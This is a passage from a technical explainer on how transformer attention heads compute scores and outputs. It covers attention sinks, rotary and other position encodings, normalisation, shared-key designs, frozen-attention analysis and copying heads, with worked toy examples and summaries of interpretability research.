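Removing the sink accounts for only part of the improvement in perplexity. The gate that never falls below 0.5 keeps the sink and still achieves about half of the best variant's gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute some of the benefit to the non-linear step a gate adds between the value and output matrices. Wang finds a separate benefit from gates on the values, which can weaken a value vector that carries mostly irrelevant information.

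Gated models also perform better on texts longer than those they trained on. Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended the range to 128,000 by adjusting the position encoding. On RULER, a long-text benchmark, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the standard model scored 31.7. Before the extension, the gated and standard models scored 79.8 and 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, so the sink does little harm at lengths the model has trained on. Any explanation of why it would interfere with the extension is still a guess.

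### Do sinks keep a model from mixing too much?

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help the model by limiting how much attention layers mix information between positions. After many layers of averaging, the hidden states can become too similar to tell apart. When a head puts more weight on a sink, it mixes in less information from other tokens. They bound how strongly a change in one token can affect the final hidden state at another position. The bound adds up all the routes from one position to the other through the layers, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. Sinks make most of those products small. Deeper models and longer texts have more routes, so they should need stronger sinks.

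The trend in the Llama 3.1 models fits this prediction, as do results from small models of about 120 million parameters that Barbero and colleagues trained on texts of different lengths. The models developed almost no sinks when trained on 128-token texts, but many when trained on longer ones. When the researchers replaced a single word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further through the hidden states if they had first removed the beginning marker.

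The marker experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In one of the paper's own small models, trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The extra mixing may be just one symptom of a model that is broken in general. In a model trained without a fixed marker, the sink formed on whatever token came first, and the loss was 2.70.

Sinks could both prevent over-mixing and let heads abstain, because a head that writes nothing also does no mixing. Gates fit both explanations too. The two differ on text length, where results from Sun and colleagues count against over-mixing as the main cause. Raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the share of heads with a sink only from 42.1% to 46.0%. When they left the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss, so that the model learned only from predictions with a long context, the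 share dropped to 13.0%. If long contexts created the need for sinks, the share should have stayed high or risen. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough for the prediction. The 120-million-parameter models may differ because they were much smaller and trained on a twentieth of the data, but no one has yet run both experiments at the same scale.

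## How do position encoding, normalisation and shared keys change the scores?

Almost no current language model computes its scores exactly as x_i^T W_QK x_j / sqrt(d_head). Most rescale the hidden state before a head uses it, and rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Many also let several heads share one key matrix. These changes determine how much of the earlier algebra still applies to a given model.

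### Biases and added position vectors

Suppose a head adds a constant vector to every query and another to every key, so that q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q and k_j = W_K x_j + b_K. Leaving out the scaling, the score becomes

q_i^T k_j = x_i^T W_QK x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T W_K x_j + b_Q^T b_K

A function like this, with a bilinear part, a linear part for each vector and a constant, is called biaffine. O'Desky proves in a short lemma that this split is unique. The constant is the score when both vectors are zero, and the part linear in x_j is the score when x_i is zero, minus that constant.

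Softmax cancels both terms that contain b_K, so the only bias term left is b_Q^T W_K x_j, which favours some tokens regardless of the query. In the small head, setting b_Q = 1 adds each position's key to its score. Position 2 had a query of 0 and spread its weight evenly. With the bias, its scores are 0 and 2, and it gives 88% of its weight to itself.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, move the biases into the hidden states. On the query side, they add W_Q^+ b_Q to the state, where W_Q^+ is the pseudoinverse of W_Q. If W_Q has linearly independent rows, W_Q W_Q^+ is the identity, so multiplying the shifted state by W_Q gives the original query, including its bias. The same method works for keys if W_K has linearly independent rows, and the score is then a bilinear form in the shifted states. The three models they studied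 comfortably satisfy both conditions.

Older models such as GPT-2 encode position by adding a vector p_j to the embedding of the token at position j. In the first layer, the score then has four parts:

(x_i + p_i)^T W_QK (x_j + p_j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j + x_i^T W_QK p_j + p_i^T W_QK x_j + p_i^T W_QK p_j

Softmax cancels none of the four terms, because each varies with the attended position. The term x_i^T W_QK p_j contains no information about the attended token, but it lets a token favour certain positions. The last term, p_i^T W_QK p_j, is a fixed pattern that doesn't depend on the text.

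Suppose the position vectors in the small head are (0, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 1). The scores of position 3 then change from 0, 2, 2 to 0, 3, 4, and the weights change from 0.063, 0.468, 0.468 to 0.013, 0.265, 0.721. The head now gives more weight to the later of the two positions that used to tie. In deeper layers, the position vector is part of the residual stream, so the score is still bilinear in the hidden states.

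ALiBi (attention with linear biases) leaves the hidden states alone and subtracts a distance penalty from each score:

s_ij = x_i^T W_QK x_j / sqrt(d_head) − μ(i − j)

The model's designer fixes the number μ for each head before training. With μ = 0.5, the scores of position 3 in the small head are −1, 1.5 and 2, and the weights are 0.03, 0.37 and 0.60. Each step back multiplies a position's weight by e^−μ relative to the others. W_QK stays the same at every distance, but the penalty can only favour nearer positions.

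### Rotary encoding gives a head one form per distance

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, is now the usual choice. It divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position i, it turns pair r by i × ω_r radians, with

ω_r = θ^(−2r/d_head), for r = 0, 1, ..., d_head/2 − 1

The number θ is called the base. With the original base of 10,000, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

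Let R be the matrix that turns every pair by one step. The head compares R^i q_i with R^j k_j. Transposing a rotation reverses it, so

(R^i q_i)^T (R^j k_j) = q_i^T R^(j−i) k_j

s_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T R^(j−i) W_K x_j / sqrt(d_head)

The positions affect the score only through the distance between them. The head has a different bilinear form for each distance, with W_Q^T R^(j−i) W_K in place of W_QK. O'Desky's theorem about balanced signs also applies to these forms.

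The small head has only one entry per query, which leaves nothing to rotate. Take instead a head with two entries, let q = k = (1, 0), and ignore the scaling. The score is the cosine of the total turn:

| Distance in tokens | Score at 1 radian per token | Score at 1/10,000 radian per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.995 |
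| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.54 |

The fast pair's score differs sharply between neighbouring tokens, but at long range it is practically arbitrary, since moving the key by three tokens nearly reverses it. The slow pair barely distinguishes neighbours and gives almost the same score to a matching key 2 tokens back as to one 1,000 tokens back, which is useful if only the content matters.

A head can use a fast pair to attend to the previous token. If the query is turned back by one step, to (0.54, −0.84), and the key stays at (1, 0), the scores at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 0.54, 1 and 0.54. If every query and key in the text has these values, multiplying the queries by a large number widens the previous token's lead as much as necessary. But a key 45 tokens back scores 0.9998, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. In a long text, the head therefore also needs pairs with other frequencies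 to break such near-ties.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that a RoPE head can attend to the previous token as sharply as desired in texts up to any fixed length. A head without position encoding can't, because if a text repeats a single token, all its keys are the same and softmax spreads the weight evenly.

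RoPE does not always make scores fade with distance, although this is the usual explanation of why it works. Scores do fade if queries and keys are identical constant vectors. But for any query and any distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance, and if queries and keys are random and independent, the expected score is zero at every distance.

### What rotation does to the analysis of a head

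Without RoPE, a head's query and key coordinates have no fixed meaning, because any invertible matrix G can mix them without changing a score. RoPE removes most of this freedom because G must also commute with every one of its rotations, so G can only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately. For a head dimension of 64, G then has 64 free parameters instead of 4,096. A researcher can therefore ask what a particular pair does. That question would make little sense for GPT-2, which doesn't use RoPE. G can still lengthen the query part of a pair and shorten the key part, or the reverse, but it can't change the product of their lengths.

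The singular value decomposition becomes more awkward because each distance has its own matrix. Franco and colleagues recover a single W_QK, and so need only one decomposition per head, by moving the rotation into the hidden states, as they do with biases. They replace x_i by W_Q^+ R^i W_Q x_i on the query side and x_j by W_K^+ R^j W_K x_j on the key side. Applying W_Q to the new query-side state gives R^i W_Q x_i, the rotated query, and the keys work the same way. However, the same token now has a different transformed state at each position, so a direction found this way corresponds to a fixed property of the original hidden state only to the extent that the rotation is slow.

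### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

The arithmetic suggests that fast and slow pairs serve different purposes, and several groups have looked for this in trained models. Barbero and colleagues studied Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs each. A pair's contribution to a score can't exceed the product of the lengths of its query and key parts, so they averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations. Slow pairs tended to have the greatest lengths in every layer, while fast pairs were noticeable mainly in the first and last layers. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer used fast pairs heavily, one attending to its own position and the other to the previous token. The apostrophe head from the previous section seems to use fast pairs to detect whether the apostrophe is one token back, and a slow band probably directs attention to the beginning token when it isn't.

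Lengths only limit what a pair can contribute, so the group also trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch. On the Wiki dataset, perplexity was 4.463 with ordinary RoPE and 4.859 with no position encoding. It was 4.441 when the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate, so those pairs evidently don't need to. But the version without the highest frequencies reached 4.459, and such small differences are weak evidence of what each frequency is for.

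In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define the distinction precisely. A head acts positionally on a text if shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. A head that does both must give all earlier positions the same score, because its scores can depend on neither the token nor the position. For heads that only approximately do both, they prove that the variance of the scores is at most the sum of the average squared deviations from purely positional and purely symbolic behaviour.

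They then gave Gemma-2 2B prompts with 256 pairs of names and favourite colours, followed by a question about one person. They swapped blocks of the prompt and compared each block's average attention weight before and after, for whole heads and for single frequencies. Slow frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The fastest scored high on both measures, which means they spread weight almost evenly.

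This appears to contradict the Gemma 7B result, where the positional heads use the fastest-rotating pairs. Averaging over blocks probably explains the difference. A pair that turns by 1 radian per token repeats about every six tokens, so averaging over several tokens flattens its pattern.

Small models trained from scratch provide more direct evidence. Urrutia and colleagues trained one-head transformers, each with a single rotation frequency, on two tasks. Models with a slow frequency failed to return the symbol at a given position, and models with a fast one failed to find the entry that matched a given symbol. Finding the last occurrence of a repeated symbol requires both abilities. Models with a single frequency couldn't do it, but models with one unrotated pair and one rotated pair could, provided the rotation wasn't too fast.

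In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, Shi, Yin and Li (2026) tested the division inside large models by intervening on one frequency at a time. They ran 100 book excerpts of up to 32,768 tokens each through several models, mainly Qwen3-4B. For each head, they removed one pair's contribution to the scores and measured how much the weights changed. In a separate test, they kept the pair but cancelled its rotation. The two tests can give different results because a pair can be important for its content even if its rotation has no effect.

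Heads that put much weight on the evidence for a question, often called retrieval heads, depended mostly on slow pairs, and cancelling the rotation of those pairs had little effect. Other heads depended more on a band of medium-slow pairs and the faster pairs above it, and cancelling the rotation of one of these pairs changed the weights about as much as removing the pair. Many heads showed both patterns, so the distinction is clearer between frequencies than between heads.

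The band's location depends on the length of the training texts. In models with 380 million parameters trained on 2,048 tokens at a time, the band's pairs completed a full turn every 2,650 to 4,080 tokens, whether the base was 10,000 or 1,000,000. Training on 4,096 tokens moved the peak to about 6,283 tokens per turn. These pairs turn somewhat less than a full circle over a training text, so each distance within the text has a different angle.

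Shi and colleagues argue that this ties a model to its training length. Cancelling the band's rotation in a trained model reduced its average score on retrieval tasks from 27.7% to 21.6% but barely changed its score on commonsense questions. When the band and all slower pairs were left unrotated throughout training, the model found a hidden sentence in texts twice the training length 98.2% of the time on the easiest of three tests, compared with 0.2% for ordinary RoPE. On the hardest test it succeeded only 26.6% of the time, and it still failed at some intermediate lengths.

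*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) measured the effect on answers instead of weights. The task was to find a random five-character passphrase in a long stretch of public-domain books. Setting the slowest 32 of 128 coordinates to zero in the retrieval heads reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random coordinates left it at 0.98. Zeroing the slowest 32 in other heads in the same layers had no effect. The direction of the result held in all five models tested and confirms an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yogatama.

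The best-supported conclusion is that models use slowly rotating pairs to match content over long distances. It is less clear which frequencies encode position, partly because the answer depends on the distance. In a simplified retrieval task, *AdaRoPE* (2026) found that the useful frequencies vary with the size of the window a head has to cover, and that standard RoPE leaves most pairs almost unused.

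Over 128,000 tokens, even the slowest pair makes about two full turns with a base of 10,000, so a perfect match can contribute negatively to the score. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, it turns by only about a quarter of a radian, and the cosine of that angle is still 0.97. Slower rotation doesn't seem to prevent retrieval heads from forming. Bayram counted 42 in LLaMA-2-7B, which has a base of 10,000, and 47 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a base of 500,000, although the two models also differ in many other ways.

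### Normalising the hidden state

Before a head computes its query, key and value, nearly every model rescales the hidden state. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Most newer models use RMSNorm, which only divides and multiplies:

x̂ = γ ⊙ x / rms(x)

Here rms(x) is the square root of the average squared entry and γ is the vector of gains. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Write Γ for the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. Leaving position aside, the score is

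s_ij = x_i^T Γ W_QK Γ x_j / [rms(x_i) rms(x_j) sqrt(d_head)]

The score is therefore bilinear in the normalised states but not in the raw ones. Analysts usually fold the gains into the weights, replacing W_Q by W_Q Γ and W_K by W_K Γ. Subtracting the average is also linear, so it can be folded into the same matrices, and the learned bias becomes a query and key bias. The two divisors can't be folded in because they change from one hidden state to the next. All the scores of query position i share the factor 1/rms(x_i), which sharpens or flattens the whole row. Within that row, the factor 1/rms(x_j) affects only the score for key position j.

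In the small head with gains of 1, the normalised states are (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41) and (1, 1). Position 3 now has scores of 0, 2.83 and 2, and its weights are 0.040, 0.669 and 0.292. Positions 2 and 3 no longer tie because normalisation has lengthened x_2, the shorter vector. Doubling all the hidden states used to quadruple the scores but now leaves them unchanged.

Normalisation also complicates splitting a score into parts. Without it, since x_3 = x_1 + x_2, the score of position 3 on itself is the sum of four scores, 0 + 2 + 0 + 0. If we normalise x_1 and x_2 separately, the sum becomes 4, but the actual score is still 2. If we instead divide every part of the state by the rms of the whole state, here 1, and treat that rms as a constant, the four scores add up exactly to the actual score.

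However, this frozen scale gives the wrong result when we remove one of the parts. Removing x_2 from the query side of position 3 leaves (1, 0), with a query of 1. The real model would normalise again and get 1.41, making all the row's scores 41% larger. For small changes, we can linearise the normalisation. With gains of 1, a small change δ to the hidden state changes the normalised state by (δ minus its component along x) / rms(x), so lengthening a hidden state without changing its direction has no effect.

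Mathematical treatments often leave all this out. Krishnamurthy puts normalisation into a catch-all non-linear function outside the attention formula, and O'Desky ignores it. With non-zero gains, the symmetric part S becomes Γ S Γ, which has the same number of positive and negative eigenvalues by Sylvester's law, so the result about balanced signs still holds. The eigenvalues' sizes can change, though, so a head's profile may look different with the gains folded in.

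### Normalising queries and keys

Some models, including Qwen3, normalise each query and key as well, in order to keep the scores from growing too large during training. Without gains, every normalised query and key has length sqrt(d_head), and the score is

s_ij = sqrt(d_head) × q_i^T k_j / (|q_i| |k_j|)

When queries and keys are normalised, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by a constant. With a head dimension of 128, the score lies between −11.3 and 11.3, although learned gains can widen the range.

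Query-key normalisation makes the scores non-bilinear even in the normalised hidden states, because it divides by lengths that depend on W_Q x_i and W_K x_j. W_QK also no longer determines the scores. Changing G has no effect in an ordinary head, but with query-key normalisation it can change the angle between a query and a key, and therefore the score. A researcher therefore needs W_Q and W_K themselves, not just their product.

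Normalising queries and keys makes the angles between them meaningful. All keys then have the same length, apart from the effect of the gains, so the head no longer prefers long keys and is close to a pure Gaussian smoother. The lengths before normalisation are fixed for any given text, so an analyst can freeze them and still split the score into parts.

### Heads that share keys and values

Grouped-query attention reduces the number of keys and values a model has to store by giving several heads the same W_K and W_V, while each keeps its own W_Q and W_O. For head h in group g,

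W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^g

W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^g

In gpt-oss-120b, the 64 heads of a layer share eight key matrices and eight value matrices, so each layer stores 1,024 numbers per token instead of 8,192. In multi-query attention, all heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Serret and colleagues note that computation still grows in the same way with the length of the text, because every head computes its own weights.

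When heads share keys, each head's score is still a bilinear form of rank at most d_head, but all the heads depend on the same key-side directions. A property of the attended token that doesn't affect the shared key therefore can't affect any of their scores. Eight independent heads of dimension 64 could use up to 512 directions, but a group of eight that shares keys can use at most 64. For example, a second head with the small head's key matrix, [0, 2], and the query matrix [0, 1] would attend quite differently, but it too would ignore the first entry of every attended state. The heads also share values, so they all take the same value from a position, then weight it differently and write it in different directions.

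Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses the hidden state instead. It computes one short vector c_j = W_D x_j for all heads, stores it, and gives each head its own matrices for turning it into a key and a value:

W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_UK^h W_D

W_OV^h = W_O^h W_UV^h W_D

In DeepSeek V3, the hidden state has 7,168 entries and c_j has 512. The 128 heads of a layer can have entirely different keys, but together they can respond to only 512 directions of the attended state through c_j. (The model also normalises c_j, which adds another scale to freeze.)

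For part of the score, a program using this design can merge the matrices by multiplying (W_Q^h)^T W_UK^h in advance, then compare the result directly with the stored c_j without computing the keys. Applying RoPE to these coordinates would prevent this, because R^(j−i) would sit between the two matrices and change with distance. DeepSeek therefore leaves them unrotated and adds a small rotated part, with 64 entries in V3, whose key all heads share. The score is then the sum of a bilinear form that is the same at every distance and a rotated form that encodes position.

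### What open-weight models use

In April 2026, Serret and colleagues described grouped-query attention as "all but ubiquitous" in modern open models. The main alternative is latent attention. In *LLM Architecture Evolution*, jianyuh (2025) lists grouped queries for Llama 4 and Grok 2.5, and latent attention for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Separate keys for every head have become rare. In *attention mechanism distribution*, Raschka counts only three models that use them: GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models. The same list shows DeepSeek V4 with compressed variants of attention and MiniMax M3 with its own sparse variant.

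RoPE remains standard, but some models no longer apply it everywhere. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* includes one example, Marin's 535-billion-parameter base model from November 2026, which uses grouped queries. Three of every four layers attend only to the last 2,048 tokens and apply RoPE to half of each head's dimensions. Every fourth layer attends to the whole text and has no position encoding, so the same W_QK again applies at every distance.

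Shi and colleagues similarly recommend handling position locally and leaving long-range retrieval unrotated. They tested 380-million-parameter models on finding a hidden sentence and averaged the results over many text lengths. An ordinary RoPE transformer succeeded in 13.8% of cases, while a mixed model, with three linear attention layers for each unrotated softmax layer, succeeded in 49.5%. A model with only linear layers reached 42.4%, so most of the improvement may come from dropping RoPE over long distances rather than from the unrotated heads. The unrotated heads made a clearer difference on the other retrieval tasks, where the mixed model scored 29.0%, the ordinary transformer 25.0% and the purely linear model 20.0%.

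## What does a head write once its weights are fixed?

With its weights held at fixed values, a head is linear in the hidden states. Its output at position i is the sum derived in the first section:

A_i1 W_OV x_1 + A_i2 W_OV x_2 + ... + A_ii W_OV x_i

The weights mix positions, and W_OV transforms each hidden state separately. Let the columns of X be the hidden states, and let A be the attention pattern, with one row for each query position. The outputs at all positions are then the columns of

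W_OV X A^T

W_OV multiplies X from the left and combines the entries within each hidden state, while A^T multiplies from the right and combines positions. The two multiplications can be done in either order. For position 3 of the small head, averaging first gives the hidden state (0.532, 0.937), and applying W_OV then gives (−0.405, 0), the same output as before.

An attended position j therefore contributes the same vector, W_OV x_j, to every position that attends to it, and the query affects only the weight that scales this vector. In the small head, position 1 contributes the vector (1, 0) with weight 1 at position 1, 0.5 at position 2 and 0.063 at position 3.

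The output is also W_O applied to a weighted average of values, and a weighted average always lies within the range of the values being averaged. The small head's values are 1, −1 and 0, so the first entry of its output stays between −1 and 1 whatever the weights are.

Like W_QK, W_OV has rank at most d_head, because every value has only d_head entries. A head in gpt-oss-120b can therefore change the residual stream in at most 64 of its 2,880 independent directions. Heads can avoid interfering with each other by writing in different subspaces, but 45 heads writing in 64 directions each would fill the stream, and each layer has 64 heads. Using different subspaces also lets several heads together move more of a token's state than any one of them could. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters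 and finds that different heads use non-overlapping OV subspaces when they attend to the previous token.

### Freezing the weights of a whole model

A researcher freezes attention by running the model twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention weights, and the second reuses them instead of computing new ones. Elhage and colleagues introduced this as a thought experiment for models that consist only of attention layers. With the attention weights fixed and normalisation left out, such a model's final outputs are a linear function of the input tokens.

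Ordinary language models have other non-linear parts, but most of these can be frozen too. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, also held constant the divisors in the normalisation steps and one factor in each feed-forward network. (The Swish function, for example, is x times the sigmoid of x, which is linear in x once the sigmoid has a fixed value.) What remains is one matrix for each input token:

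output = J_1 x_1 + J_2 x_2 + ... + J_n x_n

For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, this sum matched the real output with a relative error of about one in a million. Llama 3.2 3B gives "most" as the most likely next token after "The bridge out of Marin is the". The strongest output directions of the matrices correspond to tokens such as "most" and "one", and some of the strongest input directions correspond to "bridge" and "Marin".

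The near-perfect match is easy to get for any single input, because countless matrices give the right output and most of them are unrelated to the model. Golden's matrices are interesting because they follow from the model's own weights, but they hold only for the text Golden used to compute them.

Freezing attention patterns is now a standard step in tracing how a model reaches an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) froze attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and replaced the feed-forward networks with a substitute built from more interpretable features. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, which they drew as a graph. The model completed one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", with "DAG". In the graph, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute their own letter, partly through OV matrices,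 while "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects where heads attend, which a graph made with frozen attention would not show.

### What freezing leaves out

Suppose the hidden state at position m changes slightly. The output at position i can respond in three ways, which Do and Thai (2026), in *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers*, separate by differentiating the head's formula:

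through the value: A_im W_OV

through the key: A_im W_OV (x_m − μ_i) (W_QK^T x_i)^T / sqrt(d_head)

through the query, only if m = i: W_OV Σ_i W_QK^T / sqrt(d_head)

Here μ_i is the weighted average of the hidden states that position i attends to, and Σ_i is their weighted covariance matrix, which measures how they spread around that average. The full derivative is the sum of the value, key and query terms, but only the value term remains when attention is frozen. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) derives the same split for models of data over time, and groups the key and query terms into one "weight path".

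For position 3 of the small head, the following table gives the rate at which the first entry of the output changes.

| Entry that increases slightly | Through the values | Through the weights | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second entry of x_1 | −0.063 | +0.178 | +0.115 |
| Second entry of x_2 | −0.468 | −0.557 | −1.026 |
| First entry of x_3 | +0.468 | −0.178 | +0.290 |

(The second row is off by a thousandth because of rounding.)

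Increasing the second entry of x_1 raises the head's output, although the output appears to fall if the attention weights are held fixed. The increase slightly reduces the value at position 1, but it also increases the key there, which moves attention weight away from position 2, where the value is −1.

The second row shows a different failure, in which a change of 0.01 in x_2 shrinks to 0.0047 with frozen weights but grows to 0.0103 in the real head. Do and Thai call this a gating-induced regime switch. They found directions that behave this way in pretrained transformers of four architectures. Among the directions that full attention amplifies, random search often missed the ones that frozen attention shrinks most, so a few random perturbations are a poor check on a frozen analysis.

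Freezing the weights causes little error when the key and query terms are small. The key term contains the difference between x_m and the average attended state, and the query term contains the spread of the attended states. Both are zero if all the attended states are the same, because moving weight between identical vectors changes nothing, and close to zero if a single position holds nearly all the weight. For a head that attends to one earlier token, frozen attention is therefore accurate for small changes, though a large enough change can still make the head attend to a different token.

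### From attended token to next token

W_OV is a matrix between coordinates that have no labels. Elhage and colleagues label them by multiplying the matrix on both sides:

W_U W_OV W_E

The columns of W_E are the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary. W_U, the unembedding matrix, is the last matrix in the model and computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. The product has one column for each attended token and one row for each possible next token. Each entry is the amount that attending to the column's token with a weight of 1 adds to the logit of the row's token.

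Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let W_U be the transpose of W_E. For the small head, the table is this:

| | Attending to a | Attending to b | Attending to c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit of a | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Logit of b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit of c | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Attending to a makes a and c more likely, attending to b makes them less likely, and attending to c has no effect.

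With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for a single head has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched the tables of one-layer models for the largest entries, and many involved copying. Some were quite specialised. For example, the name " Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it, but it splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

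The table describes everything such a head can write in a one-layer model without feed-forward networks. In deeper models, it describes only one of many routes from input to output, because the attended hidden state contains more than a token embedding and later layers process what the head writes before it reaches W_U.

### A test for copying

If a head copies, attending to a token should raise that token's logit, so the diagonal of the head's table should be mostly positive. Elhage and colleagues used the table's eigenvalues to detect copying without reading the table itself. An eigenvector of the table is a combination of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of itself. If its eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in the combination raise each other's logits. These tokens might be all the plural words, or one word in its various capitalisations.

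A convenient summary of the eigenvalues is their sum divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and close to 0 for a typical random matrix. In Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying by the eigenvalue test, and inspecting their tables by hand gave the same impression.

Eigenvalues are more useful for describing W_OV than W_QK, because W_OV maps residual stream vectors to residual stream vectors. When a head reads an eigenvector of W_OV, it adds more of that vector if the eigenvalue is positive and subtracts some of it if the eigenvalue is negative. Elhage and colleagues saw some heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mostly to the current position, and suggested that these heads may be erasing information that is no longer useful.

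As they pointed out, this test can fail because the eigenvectors of a matrix need not be perpendicular. A matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower some token's logit when the head attends to that token. The small head's W_OV has eigenvalues 1 and 0, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. If we add a fourth token, d, with the embedding (0.5, 1), W_OV maps it to (−0.5, 0), so attending to d lowers d's own logit by 0.25. Yet the only non-zero eigenvalue of the enlarged table is 0.75, so the head gets a perfect copying score of 1.

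The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so a positive score means that tokens raise their own logits on average, though any particular token may not.

It is also unclear what should count as copying, because heads copy different kinds of information that a single copying score can't separate. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole concept, such as a word spread over several tokens. It finds few heads, if any, that matter for both.

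Singular vectors are a useful alternative because they are always perpendicular. They split W_OV into pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes. The small head has one pair, with read direction (1, −1) and write direction (1, 0). *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examines the five strongest pairs in heads of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In many heads, the read and write directions have similar meanings, and some heads specialise in colours, materials or locations. These labels agree well with those from an older method that has to run the model on images.

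*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes information as passing between two tokens when they jointly match a strong pair of singular vectors of W_QK and there is also a match with a strong read direction of W_OV. Including W_QK is a useful correction to reading W_OV alone, because a head writes little about a token it hardly attends to.

### Why "keep ... in mind" brings "keep ... in bay" with it

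In a one-layer model without feed-forward networks, a head affects the next token through the product of the weight that the current token gives to an earlier token and the OV table's entry from that earlier token to the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern of three tokens a skip-trigram. For example, in "keep ... in mind", a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". "Keep ... at bay" works the same way.

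Suppose one head handles both phrases, and an attention weight of w on "keep" adds 2w to the logit of "mind" and 3w to the logit of "bay".

| Current token | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| at | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The head raises "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" along with the correct phrases, and it raises "in bay" more than "in mind". Any choice of numbers that raises both correct phrases also raises both wrong ones, because the current token affects only the weight and can't make the head write "mind" in one case and "bay" in the other.

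Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the heads of their one-layer models. They thought the trade-off probably helped the model overall, but they didn't measure how much harm the errors did. The whole model may not make the same error, because the direct path from the current token to the output, W_U W_E, can lower the logit for "bay" after every "in", and a second head could handle one of the phrases. In a deeper model, a feed-forward network can combine "keep" with "in" after the head has brought them together.

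A list of skip-trigrams also leaves out the effect of other tokens in the text. The weight of 0.5 that "in" gives to "keep" depends on the scores of all the other visible tokens. If another one scores highly, the boosts to "mind" and "bay" after "in" both shrink by the same factor.

### A head that suppresses copying

Earlier work had found that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small lowers the correct answer's logit in several narrow tasks. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) concluded that the head mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

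They tested both halves of this explanation on the weights. For the OV half, they ran each token's embedding through the model's first feed-forward network, because heads in later layers don't receive the raw embeddings, and then computed a table of how attending to each token changes every next-token logit. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most when the head attended to it.

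For the QK half, McDougall and colleagues built a different table. They used a token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were about to predict that token, and the processed embedding of each token as the keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the query matched the token's own key best. A head that matches similar tokens might produce the same result, because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. They therefore repeated the test with processed embeddings on both sides. The matches were much weaker, so the head seems to respond to a prediction and not just to a repeated word.

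We can't tell from the weights how much of the head's behaviour on real text this covers, so McDougall and colleagues measured it by removing everything else the head does. For each attended token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. They then compared how far the model's predictions moved with how far they moved when the head's entire direct effect was replaced with an average. The restricted head preserved 76.9% of the effect, compared with 81.1% when they restricted only what it writes and 95.2% when they restricted only where it attends.

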